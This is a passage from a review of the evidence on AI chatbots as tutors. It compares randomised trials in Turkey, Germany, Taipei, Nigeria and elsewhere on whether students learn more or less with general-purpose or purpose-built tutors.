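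A version of the program that varied its choices had an "exercise conversion rate" of 28.1%, compared with 19.6% for fixed instructions and 19.1% for a version that always chose the option it rated best. This rate is apparently the share of conversations that led students to an exercise. Neither the rate nor the length of a conversation shows whether students learned more, and a shorter conversation can mean either clearer help or a student who gave up sooner.

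*RegulaTutor* (2026) stores the student's history outside the language model. Each entry records what happened and when, plus the concept and whether the answer was right, when available. The software finds the entries relevant to the current task and passes them to the language model to interpret. This gives a chatbot a lasting record that can be checked, but no fixed rule turns the record into an estimate of what the student knows. If language models are poor at drawing conclusions from long histories, better storage alone won't solve the problem.

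A language model can also help diagnose what a student knows. One method compared in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (2026) uses a language model to read the questions and the conversation and predict the student's responses. This matters for chatbots because ordinary knowledge tracing needs a list of right and wrong answers, which a conversation doesn't provide. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining language models with knowledge tracing gave better estimates from tutoring conversations than knowledge tracing alone.

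### From estimate to action

Few studies have tested the whole sequence from diagnosis to teaching. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* reviewed 88 studies and coded each for whether the tutor estimated what the student knew or how the student was doing, used that estimate to choose what to do, followed an explicit teaching strategy, and had a measured effect on the student's later work. The tutor followed a strategy in 62 studies. It estimated the student's knowledge or progress in only 20, and used the estimate to choose an action in 14 of those.

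Most tutors that had an estimate of what the student knew used it. The larger gap is that more than three-quarters of the studies had no such estimate. Only nine studies combined all four elements. One of them, a five-month trial in Taipei high schools, paired a language model with a program that chose each student's practice problems. The reviewers did not require a tutor to use the student's response to update its estimate and change its next decision, so even these nine may not have done that.

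The reviewers also warn that building a component into a system is weaker evidence than showing that it works. Even an accurate estimate of what a student knows may leave the lesson unchanged or change it in a way that doesn't help. Of the 88 studies, 77 judged teaching quality but only 10 directly measured what people learned, so most would not reveal either problem.

The reviewers propose changing the estimate of what a student knows and seeing whether the tutor's next action changes too. A developer could give a tutor the same wrong line of algebra twice, once with a record of ten correct bracket problems and once with a record of ten failures. The first student probably needs only a nudge to check the line, while the second needs to review what a bracket means. If both get the same reply, the record isn't affecting the teaching.

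## What students retain when the chatbot is taken away

A tutor's job is to leave students able to do more on their own. Work that students do with a chatbot is poor evidence of this, because the chatbot may have done part of it. Researchers therefore distinguish performance, which is how well students do with the tool, from learning, which they measure after taking the tool away. For example, a calculator improves students' performance on long division without teaching them how to divide.

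Employers can often be satisfied with performance. Microsoft (2025), which sells Copilot to both offices and schools, notes in a review of the evidence that researchers first studied the benefits of language models in industry, mainly as productivity gains, and that educators have different priorities. A completed algebra worksheet, for example, is valuable only for what the student learned by doing it.

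### How overreliance arises

Suppose a student has to solve 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16 for homework. The quickest thing to type is "what is the answer?", and a plain chatbot will reply with x = 1 and a worked solution. The student copies it and gets full marks without having to remember that the 3 also multiplies the 4.

*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies, explains the loss with cognitive load theory. In this theory, the mental effort of studying comes from the difficulty of the material, from confusing presentation, and from fitting new knowledge into long-term memory. A chatbot helps when it explains brackets clearly, because it spares the student confusion, but if it hands over the solution it also removes the effort that builds memory, which the OECD calls "productive struggle".

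Students may not notice that they have learned less. A student who gets stuck knows that something is missing, but one who reads a fluent solution gets no such warning, and following each line can feel much like being able to write it. Delikoura and colleagues argue that students then stop planning and checking their own thinking because nothing makes them pause. Students who believe the homework went well also have no reason to work differently the next day.

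This account is plausible, but it doesn't show how often students behave this way, or whether they might learn more from a chatbot's explanations than they lose by using it for shortcuts.

### Two chatbots in Turkish mathematics classes

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test, which took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of two chatbots, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4, or to no chatbot. They ran four 90-minute sessions that covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. The main analysis includes 839 students in grades 9 to 11.

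Each session began with an ordinary lesson in which the teacher reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board. Students then worked through practice problems, either with a chatbot on a laptop or with only their notes and textbook. Finally, everyone took an exam with no books or laptops. Each exam question closely matched a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades.

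An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the instructions for each chatbot. The plain version, GPT Base, received the text of the problem and instructions to help the student solve it, but also to follow the student's instructions carefully. GPT Tutor's instructions were never to give the full solution, to ask for the student's own work first, and to offer small hints. Teachers also supplied it with the correct solution to every problem and a list of common mistakes, with advice on responding to each.

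| Average score out of 100 | Notes and textbook | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with the chatbot | 28 | 42 | 65 |
| Exam, without it | 32 | 27 | 32 |

During practice, students using GPT Base scored 48% higher than students who had notes and textbooks but no chatbot, and students using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the group without a chatbot, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as that group.

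The 17% loss is relative to a low average score, so it amounts to only about 5 points out of 100, an effect size of about 0.2. With the margin of error, the loss could be anywhere from roughly 1 point to 10, so the trial gives good evidence of harm but only a rough idea of its size.

Students misjudged what they had learned. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better. Both chatbots narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but the gap returned to its usual size on the exam.

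### Copying or misleading answers

The researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?", its users' most common message, ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly only 51% of the time, so the harm could have come from its wrong answers rather than from students skipping the work.

Bastani and colleagues favour the explanation that students copied GPT Base's answers without reading them closely. If its faulty reasoning had misled students, they should have done worst on the exam questions that matched the problems it got wrong. Its reasoning errors lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on scores for the matching exam questions. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as reasoning errors did, although high school students should catch arithmetic errors more easily if they read the answers closely. The chat logs also support this explanation,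 since students asked for the answer in all but a small fraction of conversations with GPT Base.

A more accurate chatbot might have done less harm, but the evidence isn't conclusive. In the same analysis, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 points for problems that GPT Base always got right, with a margin of error wide enough to include zero.

This is an early result, and current models solve problems of this kind far more reliably than GPT-4 did in 2023. Better answers would make copying more rewarding, but they would also give a better explanation to any student who reads them. The study's co-author Alp Sungu told PsyPost, "We tested one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering" (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Dolan adds that the trial covered one subject in one school, when chatbots were a novelty, and measured only short-term results. Students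 took the exam at the end of the same session in which they practiced.

### Experiments in which students learned more

An ordinary chatbot can also help. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, a selective American college, in spring 2025. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a 500-word essay on it. Half could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) open. The others had Google, Wikipedia and the library website. Everyone then took a five-question test without help. About a week later they took a ten-question test and wrote a second essay, again without help. They had not known that more tests were coming.

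Students without AI got 56.3% of the first test right, and access to AI raised the score by 7.2 percentage points, an effect size of 0.28. A week later the advantage was 3.9 points on an average of 50%, an effect size of 0.21. The later result is only marginally significant (p = 0.068), meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. The gain was about a third of a question on the first test and four-tenths of a question on the second.

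The first test probably overstates the benefit, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules. Leaving out those who admitted doing so cuts the effect to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules on the later test. The AI group also wrote better unaided essays in the second session, by 0.24 standard deviations, though this difference too was only marginally significant.

The researchers think AI helped partly by changing how students spent their time. Both groups worked for about 33 minutes, but students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. In the chat logs, students most often asked the AI to explain a concept.

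*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a similar gain from an experiment with 334 university students in Berlin. The students had 25 minutes to study a few pages of an economics textbook. Some had only the text. Others also had a GPT-4 tutor that drew its answers from the book, either for the whole 25 minutes or only after 10 minutes of reading without it. All the students then took a 25-question test without the text or the tutor, and earned €0.25 for each right answer.

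Having the tutor throughout raised scores by 0.34 standard deviations compared with the text alone, while having it later raised them by 0.13, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected the students who read first and got the tutor later to do best. Students with free access still read for almost six minutes on average before their first question, then asked more as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor appeared, possibly because they had saved up points of confusion instead of clearing them up as they read.

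The difference between the two tutor groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.066), so it is weak grounds for telling schools to drop the "try it yourself first" rule. The comparison with the textbook also somewhat overstates the tutor's benefit. Nobody could take notes or highlight the text, so students without the tutor could only read for 25 minutes. Students took the test straight after studying, so the experiment did not measure what they remembered a week later.

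Although the Berlin students who had to wait barely improved their scores, their confidence in their test result rose about as much as that of the students with free access.

These two experiments differ from the Turkish one in several ways that could explain the opposite results. The students were older, and those at Middlebury were academically strong and mostly used AI already. Both groups worked in a laboratory for a fixed time, so they gained little or nothing by finishing early. The Berlin students also had no exercises to hand in, so they had nothing to copy from the chatbot.

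### Homework gains that did not reach the exam

A study in an ordinary university course is closer to the way most students use AI. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, built GPTutor for a discrete mathematics course in which students have to write proofs. One part of GPTutor was a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to ask questions and give partial hints. The other part reviewed proofs students had already written and highlighted weak passages, but did not hold a conversation.

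In a study of 148 students, researchers randomly gave one group access to GPTutor after the first midterm exam and the other group access after the second. The first group did better on homework while only it had access, with an effect size of 0.23, but the difference disappeared once both groups had access. On the second midterm, the first group scored 2.3 points lower, a difference well within the range of chance. The third midterm showed no significant difference either.

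Students without GPTutor could still use ChatGPT or any other help outside exams. The study therefore compares GPTutor with whatever else students were using, and it could have missed a benefit over working alone. It was also too imprecise to detect a small effect in either direction.

Chen and colleagues then looked at how much each student used the chatbot and the proof reviewer. Students who sent the chatbot more messages tended to score lower on the next exam, by about 3 points per hundred extra messages, even after the researchers allowed for earlier exam scores and students' confidence in their own ability. Use of the proof reviewer showed no such link. The researchers caution that struggling students may ask for more help, which would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot did no harm.

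*Generative AI alone may not be enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the analysis, linked frequent use of the proof reviewer to higher exam scores. The later analysis did not find this link, so the earlier result is not good evidence that reviewing a student's own draft works better than chatting.

Two people checked 80 of the chatbot's conversations and found that it had followed its instructions to withhold answers every time, although some students pressed it for solutions. Withholding the answer is therefore not enough to make practice carry over to an exam, which fits the result for GPT Tutor in Turkey. A student can follow hints to the end of a proof without learning how to choose the first step.

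### Taking notes and writing essays

Other experiments tested reading and writing, where there is no single answer to copy. In a study by Kreijkes and colleagues, high school students read texts and took a comprehension test three days later. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) reports that students who took notes, with or without a chatbot to question, did better than students who only questioned the chatbot. Contractor and Reyes put the benefit of taking notes as well as questioning the chatbot at 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations.

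The three-day delay makes this a better test of memory than an exam in the same session. But everyone in the comparison either took notes or used the chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether questioning a chatbot is worse than just reading. According to the summary, the researchers also did not compare the two kinds of note-taking with each other. The experiment does support giving students something to write for themselves while they use the chatbot.

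The essay study that New York's campaigners cite is much weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They also felt less ownership of their essays and had more trouble recalling what they had written. Some of these effects persisted when they later wrote without help. The team called this "cognitive debt".

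In *Comment on*, a published critique of the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) object to the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results, and they doubt that other researchers could reproduce the analysis. The poor recall can be explained without the brain recordings, because people remember little of a text they did not compose. It is a reasonable sign that participants had skipped the work of writing that essay, but not evidence of lasting damage to memory.

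### From one session to years of schooling

Short randomised experiments are good at showing a tool's immediate effect on learning, but much less informative about how that effect builds up. If a chatbot lowers students' scores by 5 points on every topic, they will finish the year about 5 points behind overall. A single session can't show whether that gap would grow or shrink. It could grow where later topics depend on earlier ones, as solving equations depends on multiplying out brackets. It could shrink if a bad exam result makes students change their habits or makes the teacher go over the topic again.

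Experiments that fix study time also leave out a main attraction of AI, finishing sooner. Contractor and Reyes note this about their own results and leave open whether widespread use of AI would raise or lower learning overall, because that depends partly on what students do with the time they save. They cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which the students who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam scores. Students who used AI but took as long as those without it scored the same as them.

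The longest record comes from ALEKS, an online program that adapts mathematics practice to each student. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses 3.2 million interactions with the program over ten years. It compares word problems, which a student can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require working on an interactive graph. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the word problems.

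On later questions that students answered under supervision, the odds of a right answer fell by a cumulative 25%. If students had previously got 70% of such questions right, that share would fall to about 64%. On unsupervised assessments, the odds rose sharply. Neither the pandemic nor weaker students joining the program easily explains the contrast, because either should have lowered both results.

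The researchers did not randomly assign AI use, and they inferred it from changes in timing and scores. FutureEd's *From the Field* rightly cautions that no single study can settle how much harm AI is doing. Still, this study gives better evidence about ordinary schoolwork than a laboratory session would, because the students chose when to use AI and how much time to save.

Chatbots also pose a problem for supporters of purpose-built tutors. ALEKS was designed for teaching and adapts to what students appear to know, based on their answers. If a student pastes in a chatbot's answers, the program will mark the skill as mastered and move on to harder work.

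### The model, the tool or the student

The Turkish, Middlebury, Berlin and GPTutor experiments all used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and their results ranged from clear harm to a moderate gain, so a general-purpose model doesn't reduce learning in every setting. In Turkey, GPT Base and GPT Tutor used the same model, but their users' exam scores differed by 5 points. The researchers assigned classes to the chatbots at random, so that difference must come from the design. The hints, the correct solutions or both could explain it, because the researchers changed them together.

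The evidence about how students use AI is weaker because they choose how to use it. At Middlebury, 61% of those who used AI had it only explain things or comment on their work, and they kept most of their advantage on the later test. Another 9% had it do the work for them. Their first essays got much higher ratings than those of students without AI, but they had no advantage when they wrote without it a week later. However, that 9% is only about six people, and they may have cared less about the topic from the start. Contractor and Reyes also cite work by Liu and colleagues in which people who asked an AI for hints later scored 0.29 standard deviations higher without it than people who asked for answers. Keener students probably ask for hints, so motivation may also partly explain this difference.

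Students' habits also depend on the tool and on what the school rewards. In Turkey, students with GPT Tutor asked for help and tried their own answers more often as the sessions went on, while those with GPT Base mostly kept asking for solutions. Advice alone on how to use a chatbot well may do little. In an experiment with 572 students at the University of Nottingham, which Contractor and Reyes also describe, brief written advice made students paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores. A school that gives marks for homework rewards the finished work, whoever produced it. Basing marks on unaided work would remove some of the reason to copy, though none of these experiments tested that change.

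The tool's design is the best-supported explanation of the harm, followed by the habits that the design and the marking scheme encourage. This only partly supports the critics of general models. GPT Tutor avoided the harm without a model of what each student knew, which suggests that students can be protected from a chatbot's worst effects without one. But teachers had to write out the solutions and likely mistakes for all 57 problems, which is the kind of work that general models were supposed to save.

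## Whether tools built for teaching produce more learning

GPT Tutor did not harm Turkish students, but they learned no more than classmates who had only notes and a textbook. Supporters of purpose-built tools promise that students will learn more. Most of the evidence for this comes from classic tutoring systems, which researchers have compared with ordinary teaching since the 1980s.

### The record of classic tutoring systems

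Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, generally favour intelligent tutoring systems. *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes* (Ma, Adesope and colleagues, 2014) combined 107 comparisons involving 14,321 people. Students who used a tutoring system scored 0.42 standard deviations higher than students in teacher-led classes and 0.35 higher than students who worked from textbooks or workbooks. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of students with one-to-one human tutors. *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2011) similarly found that, compared with no tutoring, software that responds to each step of a student's work raised scores by 0.76 standard deviations and human tutors by 0.79.

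The size of the gain depends heavily on the type of test. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, found a median gain of 0.66 across 50 evaluations. The average was 0.73 on tests written locally for the evaluation, but only 0.13 on standardised tests. Local tests tend to cover exactly the skills that students practise with the software, while standardised tests cover much else. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper (2013) looked only at school mathematics and found average gains between 0.01 and 0.09. A school that judges its mathematics teaching by state tests should therefore expect a gain much smaller than 0.66.

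The largest field trial tested Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a course that grew out of the Carnegie Mellon algebra tutors. Carnegie Learning sells the course, but the research institute RAND ran the trial and the US Department of Education paid for it. Pane, Griffin and colleagues matched 147 schools across seven states by similarity, then randomly assigned each to adopt the course or keep its usual algebra teaching (*Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale*, 2014).

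The course made no detectable difference in the first year. In the second year, with a new group of students, it raised high school scores by about 0.2 standard deviations. The middle school estimate was about as large but not statistically significant. Teachers may have needed a year to get used to the course. The course includes its own textbook and plans for lessons away from the computer, so the trial measured the whole package, not the software alone.

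### How little students use the software

Educational software can't help students who rarely use it. *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), by the education writer Laurence Holt, describes a large study of Khan Academy's practice software. Students who used it for the recommended time, about 30 minutes a week, gained 0.26 standard deviations, but only about 5% of students used it that much. Those students were probably more motivated or better organised than their classmates to begin with, so the software may not have caused all of their gain.

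Experiments often avoid this problem by creating unusually good conditions. *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (2026), a study of Khan Academy in ordinary classrooms, points out that earlier trials often relied on volunteers, extensive training and high usage targets.

Staff support can greatly increase how much students learn from educational software. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, tested Khan Academy in Indian schools with staff who set up accounts, protected weekly practice time, supervised the sessions and coordinated the content with teachers. Use rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, and mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks. The researchers conclude that the way schools organise the use of such software limits its benefits more than technology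 or content does. Because the gain came from the software and the staff support together, a school that buys only the software shouldn't expect the same result.

Adding a chatbot to practice software does not seem to produce more learning. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial of Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students used the software in daily remedial mathematics sessions that the schools already ran, and the developers had set Khanmigo to coach students rather than give answers. Students assigned to the software rose 1.3 national percentile points each term, an effect size of roughly 0.06 to 0.08. Khan Academy practice without AI produces about the same gain.

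Nearly all the students (96%) used Khanmigo at some point, but the median student wrote to it on about one practice day in three, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they had made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested questions. The trial is therefore good evidence about the effect of giving students access to an AI tutor, but weak evidence about what they would learn if they talked to it properly.

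### Tutors that give hints against plain chatbots

Showing that a purpose-built tool works better than a general one takes a trial in which one group uses the tool and another uses a plain chatbot, because a gain over ordinary lessons doesn't compare the two. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) ran such a trial with Iris, a programming tutor they had built. Iris can see the exercise and the student's code, and it gives hints but not full solutions.

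The trial began with 452 students on an introductory programming course. Each had 90 minutes to write a program that splits a sum into parts and calculates them at the same time. One group had Iris, another had unrestricted ChatGPT, and the rest had only ordinary web resources. All took a knowledge test before the exercise and another afterwards, without AI. TUM's *Study Results* gives the figures for the 275 students who remained after data-quality checks. Contractor and Reyes later converted the learning gains into standard deviations.

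| | Iris | ChatGPT | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 91 | 88 | 96 |
| Exercise score, with the tool | 57.5% | 71.8% | 29.9% |
| Learning gain compared with no AI | −0.07 | −0.01 | – |

Both tools greatly improved exercise scores but not learning. All three groups gained about the same amount of knowledge during the exercise. A separate test of how well students understood code also showed no significant difference.

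TUM's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) nevertheless favours Iris, arguing that ChatGPT is a "comfort trap" in which smooth progress hides weaker engagement and less learning. The knowledge test does not support the claim about learning. The evidence on motivation is slightly better. Students with Iris reported 0.55 standard deviations more interest in the work than students without AI, while the advantage for ChatGPT was 0.32 and not statistically significant. But the difference between Iris and ChatGPT was not significant either, so the trial does not establish that Iris motivates students more than ChatGPT does.

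The researchers had good reason to hope that Iris would do better, so the finding that it didn't is more believable. Neither of TUM's summaries names a funder. The main weaknesses are that the checks removed 39% of the students and that a single 90-minute task may be too short for a difference in learning to appear.

*AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a better result for a purpose-built tool. The tool's makers compared three groups of people learning to program, 54 people in total. One group used an unrestricted language model, another used a model acting as a teacher, and the third used the AI Cosmos system, which puts the same model into a scenario with a workbench where learners write, run and correct their own code. The teacher version and AI Cosmos both refused to supply complete solutions, so comparing them mainly tests the workbench and the scenario.

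The AI Cosmos group gained the most, both among people with low starting scores and among those with high ones. But each group had only 17 to 19 members, split between two course levels, so a few fast learners could have changed the result.

A November 2026 review of the evidence by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University includes an experiment by Fütterer and colleagues, who gave 241 German students in grades 7 to 9 either standard ChatGPT or a version that added prompts about study strategies or about why the subject is useful. Neither kind of prompt significantly improved students' knowledge, interest or effort.

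Cao and colleagues compared two kinds of GPT-5 feedback with 199 American college students. One group got the correct answer and an explanation at once, much as a plain chatbot would reply, while the other got encouragement, questions and hints first. The group that got the answer at once scored higher on a later test, although the other group reported more effort and independence. Beginners often learn a lot from a worked solution, whereas hints require them to have some idea of what to do next. This may explain the result, but the experiment did not test it.

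These experiments and the Turkish trial don't establish a general rule that a tutor should hold back answers. GPT Tutor did better than the plain chatbot, but it also had teachers' notes on every problem. The prompts in the German experiment added no information about physics or English.

### LearnLM under supervision in five British schools

Google's LearnLM has had one trial in British classrooms, held in May and June 2025 on Eedi's mathematics platform with 165 students aged 13 to 15. Google and Eedi ran the trial themselves, and both stood to gain from a good result.

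When a student got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform offered help. Some students always got a prewritten hint that matched their wrong answer. The others got a chat, and for each chat the platform chose at random between a human tutor and LearnLM. A human tutor, one of 17, checked each message from LearnLM and could approve, edit or rewrite it before the student saw it.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports three measures of success. Students first tried the same question again. If they were still wrong, they got two attempts at a similar one. Later they tried the first question of the next topic, before anyone had helped them with it.

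| | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the original mistake | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any question after the help right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Performance on the next topic is the best measure of learning, because students had to apply what they knew to something new. Students tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better there than students with human tutors, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The estimated probability that LearnLM was better is 93.6%. Its lead over the prewritten hints was 10 points and much more certain.

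The human tutors changed 25.6% of LearnLM's 3,617 messages, or 23.6% excluding changes of one or two characters. Many of the changes were small, such as deleting an emoji. The most common reason, in 44.3% of edits, was pace. LearnLM kept asking questions after students had lost patience or had found the answer and wanted to move on. Another 19.5% of edits adjusted the tone.

The tutors found nothing harmful and five factual errors, which the researchers report as 0.1% of all messages. However, the tutors found these errors by reviewing only the messages they had edited or rewritten. The count would not include an error that a tutor had missed and approved, so the true rate may be higher.

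This trial comes closest to comparing a language model with part of a classic tutoring system. The subject model of such a system would supply the same kind of prewritten hint for a particular wrong answer. A full system would also check each step and choose the next problem, so the hints are a weak substitute for one.

In this trial, too, LearnLM had help. Human tutors removed its worst messages, and Eedi gave it the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misunderstanding behind it. No group used Gemini without the training for teaching, so the results can't show how much that training contributed.

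### Personalised problems in ten Taipei high schools

In the Taipei trial, by contrast, every student had the same chatbot, based on GPT-4o, and the only planned difference between the two main groups was how practice problems were chosen. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which took place in a five-month Python programming course. Half the students worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the others, a program picked each problem from four levels of difficulty.

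The program needed a new kind of learner model. Students had to keep trying each problem until they solved it, and they rarely succeeded the first time, often because of a typing slip. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which counts only right and wrong answers, would have seen a string of failures and never concluded that anyone had mastered anything. The researchers therefore measured how many serious attempts a student needed:

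1. A language model reads the student's successive versions of the code and counts only those that change the logic, not those that fix spacing or spelling.
2. The program keeps many possible profiles of the student, each with a starting level, a learning speed and a highest level the student could reach. It gives more weight to the profiles that fit the latest count.
3. It simulates many possible sequences of future problems, finds the one with the best predicted result, and sets the first problem in that sequence.

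After the student solves that problem, the program repeats the process. It can also use the student's conversations with the chatbot, since asking why a line works suggests something different from asking for the answer.

At the end of the course, the students took a written exam without digital devices. Those with personalised problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. The gain was 0.22 among beginners and almost nothing (0.01) among students who already knew some Python. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who took part. It excludes those who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or followed a version of the course that was not comparable. Losses did not differ significantly between the groups.

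Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with personalised problems spent more time and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues estimate that this extra effort accounts for almost all of the gain. They caution that they did not assign effort at random, so the link between effort and learning could partly reflect how keen the students were.

The researchers also varied the chatbot's teaching instructions at random and found no meaningful difference in exam scores. Every version included a rule against giving direct answers, so this doesn't show that a plain chatbot would have done as well. With that rule in place, choosing better problems helped more than rewording the instructions. This benefit from problem selection is the best evidence so far for the learner model that Hooshyar and colleagues want, although the learner model here depends on a general language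 model to read the students' code.

The trial was run by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and National Taiwan University, including two who had worked on the Turkish one. Two institutes at Pennsylvania's Wharton business school paid for it, along with Amazon, the Taipei City Government and the American Institute in Taiwan, which represents the United States there.

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) report a larger trial with more than 6,000 middle school students in Tennessee. The students used NUMI, a mathematics program that already had rules for practice. Some got a language-model tutor as well as NUMI's usual help. Separately, some had to get three questions right in a row before moving on, a simple form of the mastery rule in classic tutors.

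The AI tutor made students more likely to correct a mistake on their next attempt, but it also slowed them down, so they completed fewer questions. A week later, students with the AI tutor had learned no more overall. The only encouraging result was that students with both the AI tutor and the mastery rule did better on one kind of exercise they had practised, and that gain was only marginally significant. If the combination does help, the effect over such a short period is small.

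### What teachers added in Nigeria

The Nigerian trial is the main evidence that a general chatbot can raise learning in schools. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, in nine public schools in Benin City. The researchers worked for the World Bank, and the Mastercard Foundation provided financial support. Students aged about 15 used Copilot to study English in a computer room after school, twice a week for six weeks. The comparison group had only its normal lessons.

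Students with access to the programme scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English, and 0.31 higher overall when questions on digital skills and AI were included. They also scored 0.21 higher on the school's ordinary English exam, which covered the whole year. That result matters because the researchers had not written the exam to match their sessions.

Copilot is a general-purpose model, but the researchers wrote prompts to make it act as a tutor and use examples with local names and customs. Teachers, who had three days of training, began each session by introducing a topic from the national curriculum and giving students a prompt to type in. Students worked in pairs so they could discuss each reply. The teachers walked around, kept the pairs on topic and helped them notice invented facts, but did not give lessons themselves. At the end of the session, the group discussed what it had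 learned.

A student using Copilot alone would have had none of this. The prompts served much the same purpose as the standing instructions in GPT Tutor, and the teacher made sure that students used the tool and used it for English, which software can't easily do. Khanmigo, by contrast, could coach students, but they rarely asked it to.

The World Bank's *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI* acknowledges that it "cannot isolate the effect of the chatbot alone". It still argues that the chatbot played a central role, because other tutoring programmes in the region often had smaller groups and more hours but achieved much less. This argument is reasonable but indirect, since the students got about 13 extra hours of English on average and no group spent the same hours with a teacher and a textbook.

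Another weakness is that many students did not take the final test. The researchers offered places by lottery to 657 students and put 671 in the comparison group, but only 422 (64%) of those offered places and 337 (50%) of the comparison group took the test. The remaining 759 students had similar backgrounds and earlier marks across the two groups, but they may still have differed in motivation, which the researchers could not compare as easily.

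Effect sizes are a safer basis than years of schooling for comparing the trials, because converting a gain into years depends on how much students are assumed to learn in a normal year. The World Bank's claim that six weeks produced 1.5 to 2 years of learning fits a benchmark, which Chung and colleagues also describe, of about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations per school year. Dividing the overall gain of 0.31 by those figures gives 2.1 and 1.5 years. But the overall score includes questions about AI, which the comparison group had little reason to know about. The English gain alone comes to between 1.1 and 1.6 years. For Taipei, Chung and colleagues used a benchmark of 0.20 to 0.30 a year, which converts their gain of 0.15 into six to nine months. On the Nigerian benchmark, the same gain would be nine months to a year.

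Older adaptive software has had similar results in poor countries. De Simone and colleagues cite a study of after-school teaching in India, where such software contributed to gains of 0.37 in mathematics and 0.23 in Hindi over four and a half months. The Hindi gain is almost the same as the Nigerian gain in English, but the Nigerian programme took a third of the time and used a free chatbot that didn't require anyone to write a bank of questions. The trials tested different students in different languages, so the figures can't show which tool is better.

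Google's trial in Sierra Leone avoids the problem of extra teaching time. According to Contractor and Reyes, 48 mathematics classes took part, and the analysis covered 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning in half their normal lessons, while the others continued with standard teaching. Students again worked in pairs, with goals and prompts from their teachers. The gain of 0.26 is close to the Nigerian one and suggests that a tuned general model can improve existing lessons, at least when teachers organise its use. Google ran this trial with Fab AI, so an independent replication would be valuable.

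In Nigeria and Sierra Leone, students who were already doing well gained the most. Wealthier students in Nigeria also gained more, perhaps because many poorer students had hardly used a computer before. In Taipei, weaker students gained the most. A tool that responds to students' questions may favour those who can ask good ones, a skill students don't need when the program chooses the problems.

### What the reviews conclude

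Stanford University's SCALE Initiative has reviewed this research twice in a year, and was more cautious about purpose-built tools the second time. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, March 2026) found strong causal evidence in only 20 of 818 papers. Fourteen of the 20 concerned students, and none of those took place in American schools. The review concluded that tools with teaching safeguards "show more promise" than general-purpose ones.

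Little evidence supported that conclusion. Of the 20 studies, only the Turkish trial compared students who had used a plain chatbot with students who had used a tutoring version on a later exam taken without AI. Most of the other evidence was about how helpful students found different chatbots, or how well they did while using them.

By November the review had grown to 52 studies, of which 42 concerned students and five took place in American schools. Walker and colleagues now write that educational tools "do not always outperform general-purpose chatbots". They suggest that a tool's content and guidance may matter more than its type. Most of the new studies took place in universities. A language model did part of the screening, so the review may have missed some relevant work.

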